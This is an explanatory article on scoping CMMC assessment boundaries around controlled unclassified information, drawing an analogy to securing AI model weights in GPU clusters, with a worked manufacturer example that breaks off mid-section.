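# Enclave scoping for controlled information and for AI model weights in GPU clusters

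## Controlled information, model weights and what an enclave is

Enclave scoping limits how much of a computer network has to meet strict security rules. An organisation moves its sensitive information into one small part of the network, called the enclave, separates it from everything else, and applies the rules to the enclave and the systems that guard it. American defence contractors use the technique because they must protect certain government information that is sensitive but not classified, and the expense grows with the number of machines that can reach it. Companies that train large AI models have a problem that looks similar, because the numbers that make up a finished model are worth stealing and thousands of chips may hold them at once. No law obliges these companies to draw a boundary the way a contractor does, but the analogy is useful because contractors have a detailed written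 procedure and some experience of it going wrong.

### Controlled unclassified information and its rulebooks

The contractors' information is legally called controlled unclassified information (CUI). The Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, quotes the definition on its programme page. CUI is information that the government creates or possesses, or that someone else creates or possesses "for or on behalf of the Government", and that a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires or permits an agency to handle under safeguarding or dissemination controls. An engineering drawing of a missile part is a typical example. Federal contract information is a broader and less sensitive class. It covers almost any information not meant for the public that the government provides, or a contractor generates for the government, under a contract. A small machine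 shop may well hold both kinds on an ordinary office network.

Every contractor and subcontractor whose own systems process, store or transmit CUI must protect it. This duty comes from a clause in defence contracts, DFARS 252.204-7012, not from a certification scheme. *Pentagon Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements for Defense Contractors* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the Pentagon estimates there are between 220,000 and 300,000 companies in the defence industrial base, and expected roughly 80,000 of them to need an outside assessment of how they handle CUI.

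Those companies must follow Special Publication 800-171, a standard from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Defence contracts still use Revision 2, from February 2020, which has 110 requirements. Some are technical, such as limiting access to authorised users and monitoring traffic at the network's edge. Others concern training, maintenance and paperwork, and one requires the contractor to write a system security plan that describes the system's boundary and how each requirement is met. A companion publication breaks every requirement into smaller statements that an assessor can check, and a contractor must satisfy all the applicable statements to pass the requirement.

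A supplement, SP 800-172, sets out requirements for defending against a more capable opponent, the "advanced persistent threat", an adversary with expertise and money who comes back repeatedly over a long period and adapts to the defence. The Defense Department picked 24 of these requirements for its most sensitive programmes, including penetration testing, a security operations centre that runs around the clock, and isolation of systems from one another.

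The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) is the department's three-level programme for checking whether contractors have put in place the security measures they promised. It adds few measures of its own.

| CMMC Level | Information protected | Requirements | Assessor, as designed | Assessor since July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Federal contract information | 15, from a general procurement clause | The contractor itself, every year | Unchanged |
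| 2 | CUI | 110, from SP 800-171 Revision 2 | The contractor itself or an accredited private firm, depending on the contract, every three years | The contractor itself, every three years, with a signed affirmation each year |
| 3 | CUI in the most sensitive programmes | The same 110, plus 24 from SP 800-172 | Government assessors from the Defense Contract Management Agency | Not in force |

The eCFR's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2024), the regulation behind the programme, also creates the incentive to build enclaves. It covers contractor systems that handle the protected information (CUI), systems that provide security for them, and systems "not logically or physically isolated" from the ones that handle CUI. On a flat network, where any machine can reach any other, one protected drawing on one laptop can therefore bring the payroll server into the assessment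 scope, the set of all assets that an assessor checks against the CMMC requirements. Isolating the payroll server takes it out of scope. The detailed scoping rules sort assets into five categories, from CUI Assets to Out-of-Scope Assets.

### The suspension of July 2026

Only part of this design is in force. Phase 1 began on 10 November 2025 with self-assessments at Levels 1 and 2. Since then, under the acquisition rule in the Federal Register (2025), contracting officers may not award a contract to a bidder without a current CMMC status on record for each system that will handle the information. Phase 2 was due to begin on 10 November 2026 and would have made outside certification at Level 2 a normal condition of contracts involving CUI, but the department suspended it on 13 July 2026.

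The stated reason was cost. MeriTalk, a trade publication on government technology, reports that the department cited Small Business Administration estimates of $593,800 per certification for a small business that needs a third-party assessment and about $388,600 for one that can assess itself. If those figures are right, suspending the third-party assessment saves about $205,000 per certification and leaves most of the expense in place. The suspension also doesn't change the size of the network that has to comply, whereas an enclave does.

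There was also a shortage of assessors. By late 2025 there were 92 approved assessment organisations and 633 certified assessors, according to *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base*, an analysis by the think tank CSIS. With 80,000 companies to assess, each organisation would have about 870, or some 290 a year even if the work were spread evenly over a three-year cycle. The department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, conceded that there were too few assessors to do the work by November.

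On 3 September John Tenaglia, who heads the department's contracting policy, formalized the suspension in a memo telling contracting officers to remove third-party assessment requirements from solicitations and existing contracts. The memo is a class deviation, a binding departure from the normal contracting rules, and reversing one takes more than lifting a pause, according to Washington Technology's *CMMC's Phase 2 suspension locked in with binding regulation* (2026). Self-assessment continues, alongside a few government-led assessments, and contractors can face legal action for false self-assessments. In June the Justice Department reached a settlement of roughly $500,000 with Logzone, which had allegedly reported a nearly perfect score that a government audit found to be wildly wrong.

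Under self-assessment, the contractor both draws the scoping boundary and assesses its own work. An outside assessor might have asked why a certain file server was outside the boundary, but now that question may not come up until an audit or a breach.

A CMMC Reform Task Force had 60 days, until 11 September, to review the whole programme. Davies told a conference that month that the department had received over 1,100 responses to its request for comments, and that more than half favoured a pause and some degree of reform. Scoping came up repeatedly in the responses. Contractors need to know which of their files are CUI before they can confine them, and *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform* (Harper, 2026) cites a post from Davies's office that acknowledged complaints that the department marks CUI inconsistently. The remedies listed in the post included standard guidance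 on common data types "to eliminate ambiguity in CUI scope".

The task force's options became public in late October. Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) describes them as short- and medium-term steps. Hive Systems' *CMMC Pause*, a security vendor's digest of that coverage, lists more consistent guidance for assessors, better marking of CUI, and clearer explanations of which systems need protection. Slower changes would include credit for work done under other security frameworks, a move to Revision 3 of SP 800-171, and perhaps a narrower restart of Phase 2. The options in the digest address scoping only through clearer explanations, and none would change the rule that an isolated system falls outside the assessment. As of the end of October, the department had approved none of them.

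Most contractors seem to be continuing with CMMC despite the Phase 2 pause. MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* reports a summer 2026 survey in which 78.2% of respondents were still working towards certification or already had it from a third party. Redspin, which ran the survey, performs CMMC assessments and so has an interest in the result. Pressure from customers is a plausible reason for continuing, since only 10.6% of subcontractors said that the larger firms they supply had paused their own CMMC demands.

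### Weights, and what a thief would get

A trained AI model consists of a fairly short program and a very long list of numbers called weights. Training repeatedly adjusts each weight slightly to improve the model's predictions. The work runs on accelerators, which are chips built for AI computation, such as graphics processors (GPUs) or Google's TPUs, each with its own high-bandwidth memory. A model with a trillion weights stored at one byte each takes up a terabyte. That fits on a pocket-sized solid-state drive, but it is more than three times what a single Nvidia accelerator of the 2025 generation can hold in memory. The model must therefore be split across several accelerators to answer even one question, and a company serving many users needs many such groups.

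Anyone who has the weights and knows the architecture can run the model. A thief avoids the cost of training, which is most of what the developer paid for, and also the developer's controls. A lab that offers its model over the internet can refuse requests, watch for misuse, close accounts and withdraw the model. It can do none of this with a stolen copy, and further training on a modest budget can remove much of the model's training to refuse harmful requests. The lab also cannot get the weights back. The same is true of a stolen drawing, but whoever has the drawing must still build the part, while stolen weights are a working product as soon as someone loads them.

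How strong the protection should be depends on the attacker. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav, Karpur and colleagues at RAND, 2024) proposes five Security Levels, each defined by the attacker that a lab's defences could probably stop. SL1 defends against amateurs, SL2 against a professional hacker who spends a few weeks and perhaps $10,000 on an easy target, and SL3 against criminal syndicates and insiders. SL4 defends against the routine operations of leading state cyber organisations, which RAND sketches as about a hundred people with a year and $10 million. SL5 defends against those states' highest-priority operations, with perhaps a thousand people, several years and up to $1 billion. A separate document, the SL5 Standard, is an attempt to specify the defences that SL5 requires.

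RAND's security levels and CMMC levels are both numbered, but they measure different things. A CMMC level is a count of the requirements a contractor has met, while a RAND level is a judgement about which attackers a lab's defences would stop. A lab could meet all 110 requirements of CMMC Level 2 and still learn very little about where it stood between SL2 and SL4, because those requirements were a baseline for companies holding government documents and were not designed for an attacker who wants one particular file.

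### Whether weights are CUI

Model weights are not ordinarily controlled information. To qualify, information must meet two conditions. A law or government-wide policy must require or permit controls on it, and the government, or someone acting on its behalf, must hold it. Weights that a lab trains with its own money for its own customers do not meet the second condition, whatever the model can do. The regulation also explicitly excludes information that a private organisation keeps in its own systems and that neither came from an agency nor arose from work for one.

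If a lab trains or adapts a model under a defence contract, the weights are probably federal contract information from the start, unless they are intended for public release. They become CUI if they also fall into a controlled category, such as technical information with a military use. A copy delivered to an agency could be CUI even if the identical file on the lab's servers is not, because confidential business information held by the government can be CUI. The hardest case is a model adapted on CUI documents. The definition doesn't directly settle whether the new weights are also CUI, but models can sometimes reproduce passages of their training text, so a cautious contractor would treat the weights as CUI. Classified weights would not be CUI and would fall under stricter rules.

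The CMMC measures of 2026 do not change any of this. The July suspension and the September memo concern who performs assessments, and the department's programme page, updated since July, quotes the same definition of CUI. A proposed government-wide contracting rule on CUI, which NCMBC's *CMMC Updates* describes as moving towards Revision 3 of SP 800-171, would extend similar duties to other agencies' suppliers. More companies would then have something to protect, but the rule would not turn a lab's commercial product into government information.

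Two measures from 2025 dealt more directly with model weights. In January, the Commerce Department issued a rule that would have required licences to export the unpublished weights of the largest models, but in May it announced that it would rescind the rule. Export control alone would not have made the weights CUI, because the lab would still have held them for itself, not on the government's behalf. In December, section 1513 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 required the Defense Department to write a security framework for the AI systems it acquires, building on existing schemes that include CMMC. This is the most likely way that requirements like CMMC's could come to cover weights. They would apply by contract to models the department buys, whether or not the weights were CUI.

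### Two meanings of "enclave"

Chip makers also use the word "enclave", but for something quite different. Intel, for example, sells processors that can set aside a protected region of memory for a program, and calls that region an enclave. The general term is trusted execution environment, a hardware-protected area of a processor that the host's operating system and administrators cannot read. Such hardware can usually also produce attestation, which is signed evidence of what the hardware is and which code it is running.

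A contractor's enclave is a part of a network. Firewalls, separate accounts and locked doors keep outsiders away from it, but an administrator who runs a server inside it can normally read whatever that server holds. A trusted execution environment, a hardware feature also called an enclave, is meant to shut out that administrator. It does not control the network around it, so a program running inside one can still send its data anywhere the network allows. A lab might want both, and confusing them leads to bad decisions, such as assuming that buying processors with the hardware feature settles which machines are in scope. It is best to use "enclave" only for the network, since the hardware already has an unambiguous name.

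An enclave saves a contractor money because most of the contractor's computers, such as its payroll server, don't need CUI to do their jobs. Most of a lab's equipment is accelerators, which cannot run a model without its weights, so it is unclear whether an enclave can also reduce the amount of equipment a lab must secure.

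## Sorting assets and drawing the CMMC boundary

A contractor must define its assessment scope before any assessment, including a self-assessment. The regulation doesn't prescribe a method, but its definitions suggest an order of work. The contractor traces where CUI goes, lists the assets along that path, assigns each one to a category, separates any it wants to keep out of scope, and documents the result. The steps overlap, because putting a firewall in front of a server can change the server's category.

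### Tracing the information

The contractor starts tracing CUI where it arrives or is created. A larger contractor may email a drawing, an engineer may download a specification from a government portal, or a courier may deliver paper. The contractor's own staff may also create CUI, for instance when they write up test results under the contract. The contractor then follows each copy through mailboxes, shared folders, backups, printers and machine tools until someone delivers it, sends it to a subcontractor or destroys it.

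The route includes every asset that processes, stores or transmits the information, and the eCFR defines those words broadly. An asset processes CUI if people can use the information on it, for example by opening, editing or printing a file. It stores CUI if the information is at rest on a disk, on paper or in a component's memory. It transmits CUI if it passes the information to another asset, over a network or physically. Because memory counts, a laptop that opens a drawing from a server stores CUI while the drawing is open, even if it never saves a copy.

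Encrypted copies are also part of the route CUI takes, because encrypted CUI keeps its legal status until the government formally lifts the controls, according to the Department of War's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Program (CMMC) Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). A company that holds CUI only on paper must protect it but needs no third-party CMMC assessment. Before the company scans or photographs a page, the system that will receive the image must meet the CMMC assessment requirements.

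The inventory that follows covers people, software and services as well as computers, because the regulation counts them all as assets. Each in-scope asset needs an entry, but the Department of Defense's *CMMC Scoping Guide Level 2* (2024) doesn't require the contractor to repeat every entry in the system security plan. For example, forty identical workstations need forty inventory entries but perhaps only one description in the plan.

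### The five categories

At Level 2, the contractor assigns every asset to one of five categories, and the category determines how much work the asset creates for the contractor and the assessor.

| Category | Definition | What the contractor must do | What the assessor checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUI Asset | Processes, stores or transmits CUI | List it in the inventory, describe its treatment in the system security plan, show it on the network diagram and prepare for assessment | All 110 requirements |
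| Security Protection Asset | Provides security functions or capabilities to the assessment scope | The same | The requirements relevant to the security function it provides |
| Contractor Risk Managed Asset | Could handle CUI but is not meant to, because of the contractor's policies, procedures and practices | The same | The plan. If the description is adequate, nothing more. If it or other findings raise doubts, a limited check |
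| Specialized Asset | Can handle CUI, but the contractor cannot fully secure it | List it, show it on the diagram, and explain in the plan how the contractor's own risk-based policies govern it | The plan only |
| Out-of-Scope Asset | Cannot handle CUI and does not protect CUI Assets | Be ready to justify the claim that it cannot handle CUI | Nothing |

The scoping table in the eCFR describes CUI Assets as those that process, store or transmit CUI, while the same regulation's glossary describes them as assets that *can* do so. Taken literally, the glossary would make every Contractor Risk Managed Asset a CUI Asset and leave the Contractor Risk Managed category empty. The scoping table is safer to use because it is more specific and the Department of Defense's guide follows it.

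Many Security Protection Assets never handle CUI. The Department of Defense's examples include network administrators, outside security consultants, hosted VPN services, security operations centres and the contractor's own office buildings. It also discusses software that collects and analyses security logs (SIEM), which may run on a separate network and handle no CUI but is in scope because the contractor relies on it to meet the requirements. Its logs are also in scope, including old ones in long-term storage.

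This category strongly affects how small an enclave can be. Contractors rarely buy separate security tools for an enclave, and often use those that already serve the whole company. If a central IT group runs anti-malware software on every machine, the software, its management server and the staff who maintain it could all enter the assessment scope, although the IT group's other work isn't automatically included. In return, the enclave can inherit a requirement that the wider company already meets, unless something inside the enclave would invalidate the company's way of meeting it. For instance, if the enclave's firewall blocks the company's update server, the contractor must find another way to update the machines inside.

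Contractor Risk Managed Assets leave the contractor the most discretion. An example is a payroll server on a flat network. Company policy forbids saving drawings to it and nobody has a reason to, but no technical barrier prevents an engineer from doing so. The server is therefore in scope, but it may stay on the same network as the file server that holds the drawings. The assessor normally only reads the plan's description of it. If something looks wrong, the assessor may do a limited check, which must not materially lengthen the assessment or raise its cost.

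The Department of Defense's slides *Technical Application of CMMC Requirements* (2025) advise contractors who want to avoid even that check to describe in the plan how they keep CUI off the asset, or how they would protect any CUI that someone might reach from it.

Specialized Assets are machines that ordinary security rules don't fit. The regulation names five types: government-furnished equipment, internet-connected devices such as sensors, operational technology that controls physical processes, systems that must match a government configuration, and test equipment. A typical example is a machine tool that runs an unsupported operating system and reads its cutting instructions from a controlled drawing. It certainly holds CUI, yet at Level 2 the assessor only reads about it and doesn't test it. Some of the weakest machines therefore get one of the lightest checks. The justification is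 that full compliance isn't feasible for them, so testing would mostly confirm known gaps.

The slides also include a rule for telling the last two categories apart. If the contractor cannot fully secure an asset under the SP 800-171 requirements, it is a Specialized Asset, not a Contractor Risk Managed Asset. A contractor might use this rule to put an ageing office PC in the specialized category, but that would be risky because an ordinary PC doesn't obviously belong to any of the regulation's five types.

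### What it takes to be outside

An Out-of-Scope Asset must be unable to process, store or transmit CUI, and it must not provide security protection for CUI Assets. Under the eCFR glossary, an asset can meet the first condition because it is physically or logically separated from the systems that handle CUI, or because it is inherently unable to hold CUI, like a desk lamp. Separation doesn't help with the second condition. A log server behind its own firewall may be unable to receive CUI, but if it collects the enclave's security logs, it is a Security Protection Asset and stays in scope.

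The payroll server on the flat network fails the first test because policy makes it unlikely, but not impossible, that the server will receive CUI. Once the contractor moves it to a network segment that the engineering file server cannot reach, it passes, and the assessor does not need to examine it further. Only assets that the contractor wants to keep out of scope need this separation, so in-scope assets may share a network.

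SP 800-171 permits this reduction in scope. Under Revision 2, in a passage that the Department of Defense reproduces, organisations that set aside particular components for CUI can narrow what the requirements cover by keeping those components apart in "a separate CUI security domain", which in practice is the enclave. They can do this with, for example, "subnetworks with firewalls or other boundary protection devices" and mechanisms that control the flow of information. The domain may use "physical separation, logical separation, or a combination of both". The stated benefit is adequate security for CUI without raising the organisation's security beyond what it needs for its own missions, operations and assets.

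*Protecting Controlled Unclassified Information in Nonfederal Systems and Organizations* (Ross and Pillitteri, 2024), Revision 3 of the same standard, keeps this passage almost word for word. The Department of War intends to adopt Revision 3 through future rulemaking, so the legal basis for enclaves should remain.

Physical separation means that two assets have no connection, wired or wireless, and data moves between them only when someone carries it, for example on a USB drive. Logical separation means that the assets are connected but software or network equipment prevents data from passing between them. Contractors usually do this with firewalls, routers, virtual private networks and virtual local area networks, which divide one physical network into several. In both cases the contractor has to check what data can actually pass. A firewall that only records traffic between two segments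 doesn't separate them. A stand-alone computer that receives drawings containing CUI by USB drive is a CUI Asset, even if it has no connection to other assets.

The Department of War holds that encryption alone does not create logical separation, because encryption protects the content of data without preventing its transfer. A contractor therefore cannot leave two groups of machines on an open network, encrypt the drawings and declare one group out of scope.

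Encryption does help when CUI leaves the enclave, however. Many enclaves connect to the internet through the company's ordinary routers. Those routers stay out of scope if the contractor properly encrypts all CUI before it leaves the enclave and the enclave is otherwise logically separate. The department allows this even though encrypted CUI is still CUI and a router that carries it would seem to transmit it. It accepts the risk for data in transit but not in storage, so a cloud provider that stores only encrypted CUI must meet the same standard as one that stores it unencrypted. This distinction comes from the department's published answers, not the scoping table. Those answers presumably have no more legal weight than the department's scoping guides, which carry a notice that they lack the force of law.

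### Virtual desktops

In a virtual desktop system, a common arrangement, the user's desktop runs on a server, and the user's laptop or PC displays the picture and sends back keystrokes and mouse movements. The regulation explicitly classifies the laptop or PC as an Out-of-Scope Asset if its configuration allows no CUI to reach it beyond those keyboard, video and mouse signals. A contractor with fifty engineers can then keep CUI on a few servers and leave fifty laptops out of the assessment.

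Ordinary virtual desktop products may not qualify with their default settings. Some cache data on the user's machine, and some let the virtual desktop reach the local disk and printers. The Department of War requires the contractor to turn these features off on the server side, so that a laptop the contractor doesn't manage cannot turn them back on. The server must also block copying and pasting, file transfers and any other exchange of data, and the configuration must prevent screenshots. Only authorised users may connect, and they must do so from permitted locations with a second authentication factor separate from the laptop, such as a hardware token.

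An assessor will check the configuration. If one setting allows files to reach the laptops, each laptop changes from an Out-of-Scope Asset, to which no requirements apply, to a CUI Asset, to which 110 requirements apply.

The rule treats an image of a document differently from the document itself. The drawing still appears on the laptop's screen, and spyware already on the laptop could record the screen or the keystrokes regardless of the server's restrictions. The thief would get only what the user opened, about as fast as the user opened it. That is a sensible tradeoff for guarding against carelessness and thieves who want the whole file store, but it protects less well against a patient intruder who wants one particular drawing.

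### Services from other companies

Most small contractors pay another company to run part of their computing. CMMC treats that company as an external service provider only if CUI or security protection data is on the company's own assets. Security protection data is information that would help an attacker get in, such as enclave passwords, security logs, firewall settings, or a list of unpatched machines.

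| What the provider handles | If the provider is a cloud service | If it is not a cloud service |
|---|---|---|
| CUI, with or without security protection data | It must meet the FedRAMP Moderate baseline or an equivalent | Its services are in the contractor's scope, and the assessor covers them in the contractor's assessment |
| Security protection data only | Its services are in scope as Security Protection Assets | The same |
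| Neither | It is not an external service provider | The same |

FedRAMP is the government's programme for authorising cloud services, and Moderate is the middle of its main security baselines. The Department of Defense says there is no registry of services that are equivalent to Moderate but not authorised. A contractor using one has to evaluate the provider's evidence itself, which is difficult for a small manufacturer such as a machine shop.

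The second row includes companies that don't think they handle anything sensitive. A remote IT helpdesk that keeps the administrator passwords is in scope even if it never sees a drawing, and so is a security firm that stores the enclave's logs. Neither needs its own CMMC certificate, although a provider may get one voluntarily to make its customers' assessments easier. An online accounting service would usually fall in the third row.

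The table applies to external providers regardless of ownership, and a corporate group's central security operations centre can be external to the subsidiary seeking assessment. However, a provider that supplies only staff needs no assessment if the contractor provides all the processes, technology and facilities.

Whether a provider is a cloud service can be hard to decide. Under the regulation, a cloud service gives customers on-demand access to shared computing resources that they can acquire and release quickly, with little involvement from the provider. Renting a physical server in a data centre doesn't fit that description, and neither does hiring a firm to configure a cloud subscription in the contractor's own name. In the department's view, a firm that owns the subscription and divides it among its customers is probably a cloud provider. The slides describe a grey area between these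 cases and advise contractors to document the arrangement in the system security plan.

In every case, the contractor keeps some of the responsibility. Its own equipment that connects to the cloud service remains in scope, and the provider must supply a customer responsibility matrix, which lists the requirements the provider meets and those left to the contractor. A requirement can easily go unmet, for instance if the provider offers multi-factor authentication and the contractor never turns it on.

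### Recording the boundary

The asset inventory, the network diagram and the system security plan together define the boundary. The plan matters most, because an assessor cannot complete an assessment without an up-to-date one. A contractor that otherwise scores at least 80% has 180 days to fix certain lesser gaps, but this allowance doesn't cover a missing plan.

The Department of Defense does not require a contractor to document Out-of-Scope Assets, but the contractor must be prepared to justify leaving them out. A prudent contractor will therefore keep the firewall rules and the results of a test showing that, for example, a payroll server cannot reach the enclave.

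An assessment is valid only for the scope it covered. Expanding the network or merging with another company generally calls for a new assessment, while adding a workstation in the way the plan already describes does not. In the Department of War's example, a contractor that passed its assessment without Wi-Fi and later installs it needs a reassessment, because nobody has assessed the Wi-Fi requirements on that system. Replacing an old firewall with a newer one of equal or better capability doesn't require a reassessment. In less obvious cases, the senior official who signs the yearly affirmation of compliance decides, and bears the legal risk of getting it wrong.

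### How Level 3 narrows the choices

Level 3 is for the department's most critical programmes, and the department expected about 1,500 companies to need it. Its requirements were not due to enter contracts until Phase 2, which the department suspended before it began, but its scoping rules remain in the regulation. They are worth studying because they are designed for advanced persistent threats and therefore remove most of the discretion that Level 2 allows.

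The old machine tool, a Specialized Asset, gets more scrutiny at each level. Under Level 1, which protects federal contract information, Specialized Assets are out of scope. Under Level 2, the assessor reads about the machine in the plan. Under Level 3, government assessors test it against all 24 additional requirements and carry out a limited check against the original 110.

The contractor may put another device, such as a proxy, between the machine and the rest of the network to meet requirements that the machine cannot meet itself. The Department of Defense's *CMMC Scoping Guide Level 3* (2024) also indicates that a contractor need not prepare Specialized Assets for full assessment if they sit on a purpose-specific network with no connection to the internet or other networks. The regulation's Level 3 table omits that exception, so a contractor would be wise to confirm it with the assessors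 first.

Level 3 drops the Contractor Risk Managed Asset category. Any of these assets within the Level 3 scope become CUI Assets, and assessors test them as such. The payroll server, which a policy was enough to cover at Level 2, must now meet the same requirements as the engineering file server or move behind a barrier. The change makes sense because a policy against saving drawings to the payroll server influences employees but can't stop an intruder who has taken over the server from using it to reach the drawings.

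At Level 2, a FedRAMP Moderate authorisation is sufficient for a cloud provider. Level 3 also requires evidence for the 24 additional requirements, which apply wherever the CUI goes, including the cloud. The contractor must show that either it or the provider meets each one.

The Level 3 scope must be the same as the Level 2 scope or a subset of it. A contractor could build a small, more restrictive enclave for its most sensitive programme within a larger one for ordinary CUI. Before the Level 3 assessment starts, the contractor must already hold a Level 2 certification from an outside assessor and have closed every outstanding item. The government assessors may recheck any Level 2 requirement on any asset in scope, and can pause or end the assessment if they find a failure. The department therefore suggests that a contractor heading for Level 3 consider having its Contractor Risk Managed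 Assets assessed as CUI Assets during the Level 2 assessment.

Isolation also becomes compulsory under requirement 3.13.4e of SP 800-172, one of the 24. SP 800-171 allows a contractor to isolate components to reduce its costs, but a contractor willing to secure its whole network does not have to. ND-ISAC's *CMMC Requirement SC.L3-3.13.4E*, a guide from a defence industry group that shares security information, gives the CMMC wording, which requires contractors to employ "physical isolation techniques or logical isolation techniques or both" in their systems and system components.

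The requirement leaves the choice of technique open, and the discussion that NIST attaches to it sorts the possibilities into three degrees:

- Logical isolation keeps CUI and other information apart on shared equipment. Examples are virtual machines, virtual local area networks and software that tags CUI and restricts where it can go.
- Partial physical and logical isolation adds some dedicated hardware, or networks that physical means or cryptography set apart. Users might work through a virtual desktop that allows no file transfers unless two people authorise them.
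- Complete physical isolation gives the enclave its own servers and user machines. Its network is either physically isolated or logically separate with end-to-end encryption.

Under the Level 2 guide, physically separate assets have no connection at all, whereas NIST's complete physical isolation can include a shared network if the traffic is separate and encrypted. NIST also lists encryption with distinct keys among the mechanisms that can protect a boundary, but the Department of War does not accept encryption alone as logical separation for scoping. A contractor might therefore count encryption towards the isolation requirement but be unable to use it to put an asset out of scope.

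Level 3 keeps some of the latitude of Level 2. Its table defines Out-of-Scope Assets exactly as the Level 2 table does and keeps the virtual desktop rule, even though spyware on an unmanaged laptop is a more serious concern when the adversary is a state. The wording of 3.13.4e alone would also let a contractor comply by using virtual networks on shared switches. NIST warns against choosing this casually, because the technology that enforces logical isolation can become a high-value target and bring its own vulnerabilities. NIST also classes any communication across the boundary as remote access, including an administrator's routine maintenance from elsewhere in the same company.

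These texts come from the February 2021 edition of SP 800-172, the one CMMC incorporates. NIST replaced that edition in May with *Enhanced Security Requirements for Protecting Controlled Unclassified Information* (2026). The law firm Wiley, in *Contractors Should Prepare as NIST Finalizes Enhanced Security Requirements* (2026), advises contractors to plan for the new edition before the department adopts it.

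A contractor has to show the assessor that the isolation works as described, whichever technique it uses. ND-ISAC recommends describing the design in the system security plan, perhaps with a high-level diagram, and leaving out details that change often. The assessor will want to see those details during the assessment, including subnet and virtual network identifiers, the hardware and software that guard the boundary, and the access control lists that determine what may cross it.

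## A contractor's enclave worked through, and how it fails

A hypothetical manufacturer shows how much an enclave can reduce the assessment scope. It has 400 staff and makes metal parts from drawings that larger defence contractors send it. The drawings are CUI, and 30 people handle them: engineers, quality inspectors and contract managers. All 400 staff work on one flat network.

The network has 372 devices: 280 PCs and laptops, 18 servers, 12 switches and Wi-Fi access points, 2 firewalls, 10 printers, 40 machine tools and 10 test instruments. The regulation also treats people and buildings as assets, but the example omits them for simplicity.

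### Counting assets with and without the enclave

If the company changes nothing, all 372 devices are in scope. The CUI Assets are the 30 PCs used by people who handle drawings, the 3 printers those people use, 5 servers (for engineering files, drawing management, mail, printing and backup), and the 12 switches and access points. Contractors often overlook network equipment that CUI passes through, according to *CMMC Scope* (Camejo, 2026), a guide from the security consultancy TrustedSec. The 10 Security Protection Assets are the firewalls, four servers that handle logins, logs and anti-malware software, and the PCs of four IT administrators. The machine tools and test instruments are Specialized Assets. The other 262 devices, mostly office PCs, are Contractor Risk Managed Assets.

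Now suppose the company builds an enclave and gives the 30 people virtual desktops inside it. Their laptops then fall out of scope. The enclave's CUI Assets are the 30 virtual desktops, the 2 servers that run them, a file server, a drawing-management server, a transfer server for exchanging files with customers, a printer and 2 switches. Its Security Protection Assets are a firewall, a gateway that admits users, a server for logs and security updates, and 2 workstations used only for administration. The company also has to clear the old drawings out of the office mailboxes, file shares and backups, or the old servers will still hold CUI.

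| Category | No enclave | Enclave as planned |
|---|---|---|
| CUI Assets | 50 | 38 |
| Security Protection Assets | 10 | 5 |
| Contractor Risk Managed Assets | 262 | 0 |
| Specialized Assets | 50 | 0 |
| **Total in scope** | **372** | **43** |
| Out-of-Scope Assets | 0 | 372 |

The enclave shrinks the scope by almost nine-tenths but reduces the assessor's work much less. The assessor tests 43 assets, 30 of which are copies of one virtual desktop, instead of testing 60 and mostly reading about another 312.

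Most of the saving therefore has to come from the company's own work on the 262 Contractor Risk Managed Assets. The size of that saving depends on whether a contractor must apply all the Level 2 requirements to these assets, which is disputed. Camejo holds that it must, even though an assessor will normally only read about the assets. On that view, without an enclave the company has to bring every office PC up to the standard. A company that relies on the assessor's light check might decide an enclave isn't worth building.

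### What the official cost figures cover

The Department of Defense (2024) published assessment cost estimates with the CMMC rule. A manufacturer with 400 staff normally counts as a small business, because the federal size limits for manufacturing start at 500 employees.

| Level 2 assessment | Defense Department, 2024, small company | Defense Department, 2024, larger company | SBA, 2026, small company |
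|---|---|---|---|
| Self-assessment | $34,277 | $43,403 | $388,600 |
| Third-party assessment | $101,752 | $112,345 | $593,800 |
| Costs included | Preparing, assessing, reporting and first affirmation | The same | Total compliance |

Of the $101,752, $31,234 goes to the outside assessor for 120 hours of work by a team of three. Another $45,809 pays the company's IT provider to help the company prepare and to take part in the assessment. Most of the rest is the cost of a director's time.

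These estimates don't show how much an enclave saves because they vary with the size of the company, not the size of the scope. The invented manufacturer would get the same figure with 372 assets in scope or 43. According to the rule, though, the "size and complexity of the enterprise or enclave under assessment" does affect the cost.

The department also left out the cost of meeting the 110 requirements because, it said, contractors should have met them by the end of 2017. It estimated implementation costs only for the 24 extra requirements at Level 3. It put these at $2.7 million initially and $490,000 a year afterwards for a small company, and $21.1 million initially and $4.12 million a year afterwards for a larger one.

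The Small Business Administration's later figures, in SBA (2026), do include the cost of compliance, but they estimate how high the total can go, not the average. Subtracting the Defense Department's self-assessment figure from the SBA's leaves about $354,000 for everything except the assessment. CSIS lists what a company might have to buy, including login tools, encryption, monitoring and security staff. Some of these costs grow with the number of machines, and others, such as writing policies, don't. If half of the $354,000 grew in proportion to the number of assets, going from 372 to 43 would save about $157,000, less the cost of the enclave's own servers and licences. The half is a guess, but on that assumption an enclave could plausibly save more than the $67,000 that a small company saves by assessing itself, according to the Defense Department's figures.

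The SBA's figures imply that this last saving is $205,000, three times as much. If the 2024 estimate is more accurate, suspending third-party assessments removed a fairly small part of the cost.

### Five ways to break it

The manufacturer's plan is sound on paper, but suppose it overlooks five ordinary habits. An outside assessor could catch each of them, but since July contractors have usually assessed themselves.

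To avoid running a second set of accounts, the company lets the enclave use the office identity service. This service runs on two domain controllers, the servers that check passwords and control who may log in to what. Because they now provide a security function to the enclave, they become Security Protection Assets, as do the four PCs that IT administrators use to manage them. Camejo extends the category to assets that protect other Security Protection Assets, which adds the office anti-malware server. The scope grows from 43 assets to 50.

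The seven extra assets matter less for their number than for what they can do. Whoever controls a domain controller can reset an engineer's password and log in as that engineer, unless the second authentication factor depends on a separate system. An assessor could find the enclave's dependency on the domain controller by watching an engineer log in and asking which server approved the login. The enclave's firewall must allow traffic to that server, but the network diagram doesn't show it inside the boundary.

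The machine tools cause a bigger problem. An engineer sends a cutting program through the transfer server to a workshop PC, and a machinist loads it from there onto a milling machine over the office network. The program describes the shape of a controlled part, so the mill now holds CUI. The mill counts as a Specialized Asset because it cannot authenticate individual users, like the machine console in one of Camejo's examples.

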